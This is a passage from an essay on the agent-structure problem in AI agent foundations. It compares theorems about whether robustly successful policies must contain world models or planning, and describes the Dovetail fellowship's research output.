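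The claim is trivially true if no policy passes. This happens with the 18-gate limit in the light-switch task, and with Altair's limit statement under simplicity weights. One example of a policy that passes, preferably a planner, is enough to rule this out.

The claim is also trivially true if the definition of structure is so loose that everything satisfies it. The golf putter fixed at 63 degrees is a model under the good regulator theorem, and the doorstop has a model under Virgo and colleagues' definition. Richens and colleagues make a similar complaint about representation theorems, which show that a sufficiently consistent agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility under some set of beliefs. It may be possible to assign a world model and a utility function even to a policy that acts purely at random, although random actions don't require a world model.

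A test that already requires the structure in question is a less clear-cut case. Rewarding a policy for bets on the next state, or for threshold bets on future observations, is close to eliciting its probabilities directly. One can compare what the test requires with what the theorem establishes. In the driver example, the observer asks only which road the driver would take but learns how a hidden cause affects a hidden effect, so the theorem establishes more than the test directly requires.

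The claim is trivially false if the task is easy. For example, the wall-follower solves every maze without loops, and the copier completes every corridor. The claim is also trivially false if a table fits within the limits, as it does in a single known environment or under simplicity weights without a cap on length. Trying the constant policy and the copier will reveal many easy tasks, and counting the table's rows will show whether it fits.

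Fixing one of these problems can cause another. Suppose we try to stop the copier from passing by showing each signal k cells before the policy needs it. The policy must then remember k signals, which takes at least 2^k internal states, or 1,024 for k = 10. An automaton of that size can still pass by copying the signals after a delay, without planning. If we instead show the whole pattern at the entrance and nothing afterwards, an automaton with q states can complete at most q corridors of each length, because its state after reading the pattern determines everything it does next. Its score then grows no faster than a constant policy's, so no automaton passes.

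Whether a setting is trivial also depends on the claim. In the original corridors, "robust policies are agents" is false for an uninteresting reason, but Cross's repaired claim, that the automata of robust policies contain certain loops, is true and takes some work to prove. The linear regulator is even further from trivial, because some controllers pass its test, constant ones fail, and the test is defined without reference to integrators. The theorem that passing controllers must contain an integrator is one of the most solid in the field, but an integrator is a much smaller structure than an agent.

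### Arguments about a shared setting

Nobody seems to have published a case for or against adopting one benchmark setting for the agent-structure problem. A few remarks come close.

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* recommends proving or disproving much simpler versions first. Altair's limit statement fixes the environment class and the difficulty of the performance measure because he suspects that "there are single choices for those parameters" that would show the essential behaviour. This gives some support to looking for one good setting, but he adds that the best possible result would hold for any choice of these parameters.

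Altair also hopes that the theorem will supply the definition of an agent. Claude Shannon derived his measure of information from a few intuitive axioms, and people took the derivation as a strong reason to adopt the measure. Altair thinks that if an intuitive criterion of robust success implied one particular structure, people would have a similar reason to call that structure an agent. Cross likewise wants to derive a natural definition of agent-like structure from natural definitions of robust behaviour. Researchers who expect the work to produce a definition have little reason to agree on one beforehand, though they could still share a policy class, an environment class and a test.

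Dovetail comes closest to explaining the lack of a standard. *Our research agenda* says that the problems Dovetail works on "do not come with well-defined success criteria", and that the task is to find definitions that people will come to accept. *Pre-paradigmatic*, also from Dovetail, draws on Thomas Kuhn's idea of a scientific paradigm and says that agent foundations has an agreed cluster of phenomena and problems to explain, but no generally agreed set of concepts, theories or methods. These accounts describe the situation well but don't explain why people haven't accepted the existing settings.

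*What Capable Agents Must Know* comes closest to arguing against a single benchmark. Nayebi writes that "different diagnostics select different structure", and that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test. If he is right, a benchmark would reveal only the structure that its tests require. For example, a benchmark built from yes-or-no bets would favour agents that remember whatever changes the correct bet, but might not require planning.

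Without a published explanation, one has to infer the reasons from the results themselves and from how people have worked on them.

### Results that do not add up

Each setting's theorem establishes a different property. For linear regulators it is a copy of the disturbance's dynamics, for finite automata a loop, for many goals a set of recoverable probabilities, and for bets a set of distinctions in memory. In general, none of these properties implies or forms part of another, so the theorems are not steps toward a single theorem. The copier has loops but contains no estimate of any transition probability. The transition probabilities can be recovered from a finite table of correct first actions for the either-or goals, but the table has none of the required loops. The integrator copies the generator of a constant disturbance but contains no information about how strongly the room responds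 to cooling.

The results also rest on different assumptions. Cross's result requires a set of environments or goals that grows without limit, and policies with fixed memory. The result from Richens and colleagues requires competence at goals up to a fixed depth in one finite environment, and places no limit on memory. The linear theorem excludes any controller that can branch. A single policy usually cannot satisfy all these conditions, so the conclusions don't simply combine.

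Results are easier to compare when they differ in only one choice. Batra keeps the environments and the standard of optimality fixed and varies the reward, which puts the three cases in a strict order. Environments that look alike under rewards on the next state also look alike under state-action rewards, and those that look alike under state-action rewards also look alike under state rewards. Neither statement holds in reverse. But Batra cannot place the work of Letcher and colleagues in this order, because each uses information the other lacks. Letcher and colleagues use numerical Q-values for a few rewards, while Batra uses only the best actions but for every reward of a given form.

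Richens and colleagues compare two settings to show why adapting to described shifts takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose an environment has two variables, X and Y, that change in the same step. The transition function gives the joint probability of their next values, but almost any such function is compatible both with X causing Y and with Y causing X. An agent can therefore be optimal for every goal without knowing which variable is the cause, but it needs to know this to adapt to every described shift. Few other pairs of settings have been compared in this way.

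Even a single algorithm can serve two definitions of structure. Richens and colleagues recover the environment's true transition probabilities by assuming that the agent succeeds. If we instead assume that the agent does well according to its own model, the same algorithm recovers that model, which may be wrong about the world. The second version has to assume that the agent has a model, so it cannot show that successful agents need one.

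### What the proofs leave out

None of the settings with a theorem defines planning, and none derives a representation of values from success. This is probably the main reason people interested in agents have not adopted any of them.

Theorems that recover a world model from a policy and its goals don't recover values, because the goals are an input. Richens and colleagues point out that planning uses an environment and a goal to find a policy, inverse reinforcement learning uses an environment and a policy to find the goal, and their own theorem uses a policy and its goals to find the environment. A single environment or goal is not always enough. Fully identifying a reward takes the optimal policy in several environments, just as identifying the environment takes the optimal policy for several goals.

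Planning is harder to define than a world model because it has no counterpart outside the policy. One can check a recovered probability of 0.3 by pushing the door many times, but the environment contains nothing to compare a search over plans against. The theorems can also hold when there is hardly any planning to find. Cifuentes notes that the policy in his proof for hidden states, which can move at random after its first step, needs only the arithmetic for working out which alternative is likelier to succeed. Randomised algorithms often rely on simple facts too. For example, a standard randomised test for prime numbers uses well-known facts about remainders, while the corresponding deterministic test requires a deeper understanding of polynomials.

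Choosing one program as the ideal agent and counting the extra bits needed to turn it into the policy under examination would make Altair's degree of agent structure precise, but it would wrongly rate the agent's own lookup table as very close to an agent. However many rows the table had, a short instruction could produce it by running the agent on every history up to some length and listing its actions. A constant policy would also count as very close, since the instruction can be to ignore the agent and always wait. Counting the bits needed to turn the policy back into the agent would put the constant policy further away, but a planner written in a different style could be nearly as far.

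### A small research effort

Few people have worked on the problem directly. By March 2026, LessWrong's index page for the topic listed only eight posts, the first from August 2019. The list leaves out Cross's theorem and *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, but a complete one would still be short.

Altair's *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025) describes one attempt in detail. He received 14 applications, interviewed four people and accepted three, and a fourth fellow continued from his AI Safety Camp team. A $60,000 grant paid for the programme. By mid-February the fellows had worked about 1,000 hours in total, roughly half a year of full-time work for one person. They had written four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, but no papers. Altair said this was because they had no results to publish yet.

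He gave several reasons. New fellows needed about three months, the original length of the fellowship, to learn the background. Experimental projects can often produce a paper in that time because even an unexpected result is worth reporting, but he thought useful progress in agent foundations usually takes longer. He also partly blamed his own inexperience. He let the fellows choose the projects that interested them most, so the four of them worked on four different projects, which reduced collaboration and made it harder for him to follow and help with the work. In retrospect, he thought some of them would have been equally happy with other projects, so he could have arranged for more of them to work together.

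The group has produced much more since then. A grant from the Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a British public funding body, paid for a second fellowship of ten weeks, which some fellows could extend to a year. In its call for applicants, Dovetail planned for four to six people and again offered a wide choice of projects. The suggestions included searching for more plausible goals in the theorem of Richens and colleagues, formalising the fragility of value, and comparing utility functions with rewards. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* lists five talks for early 2026, on subjects ranging from Cross's automata to computational mechanics (the study of the memory needed to predict a process).

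Three papers followed in 2026. In February, Cifuentes extended the theorem on many goals, and *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* presented the n log m result for optimal policies. In August, Batra published a classification of environments that look alike. Harwood has also written explanations of a theorem by Touchette and Lloyd on information and control, and worked on natural latents, a proposal about which features of the world different agents will represent. Both topics belong to agent foundations, but neither provides a common test for agent structure.

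Cifuentes's paper is dated less than five months after applications for the second fellowship closed. Starting from a theorem with precise definitions let him ask which of its assumptions were necessary. This is only one case, but it suggests that a shared setting can speed up work even if it is not the right one for the whole problem.

The finite controlled Markov process is the closest thing to a standard today. All three Dovetail papers use it in some form, as do Lu and colleagues, Khetarpal and colleagues, and the fully observed part of Nayebi's work. But they agree only on the type of environment. The three Dovetail papers each use a different test, and non-planners can pass each of them.
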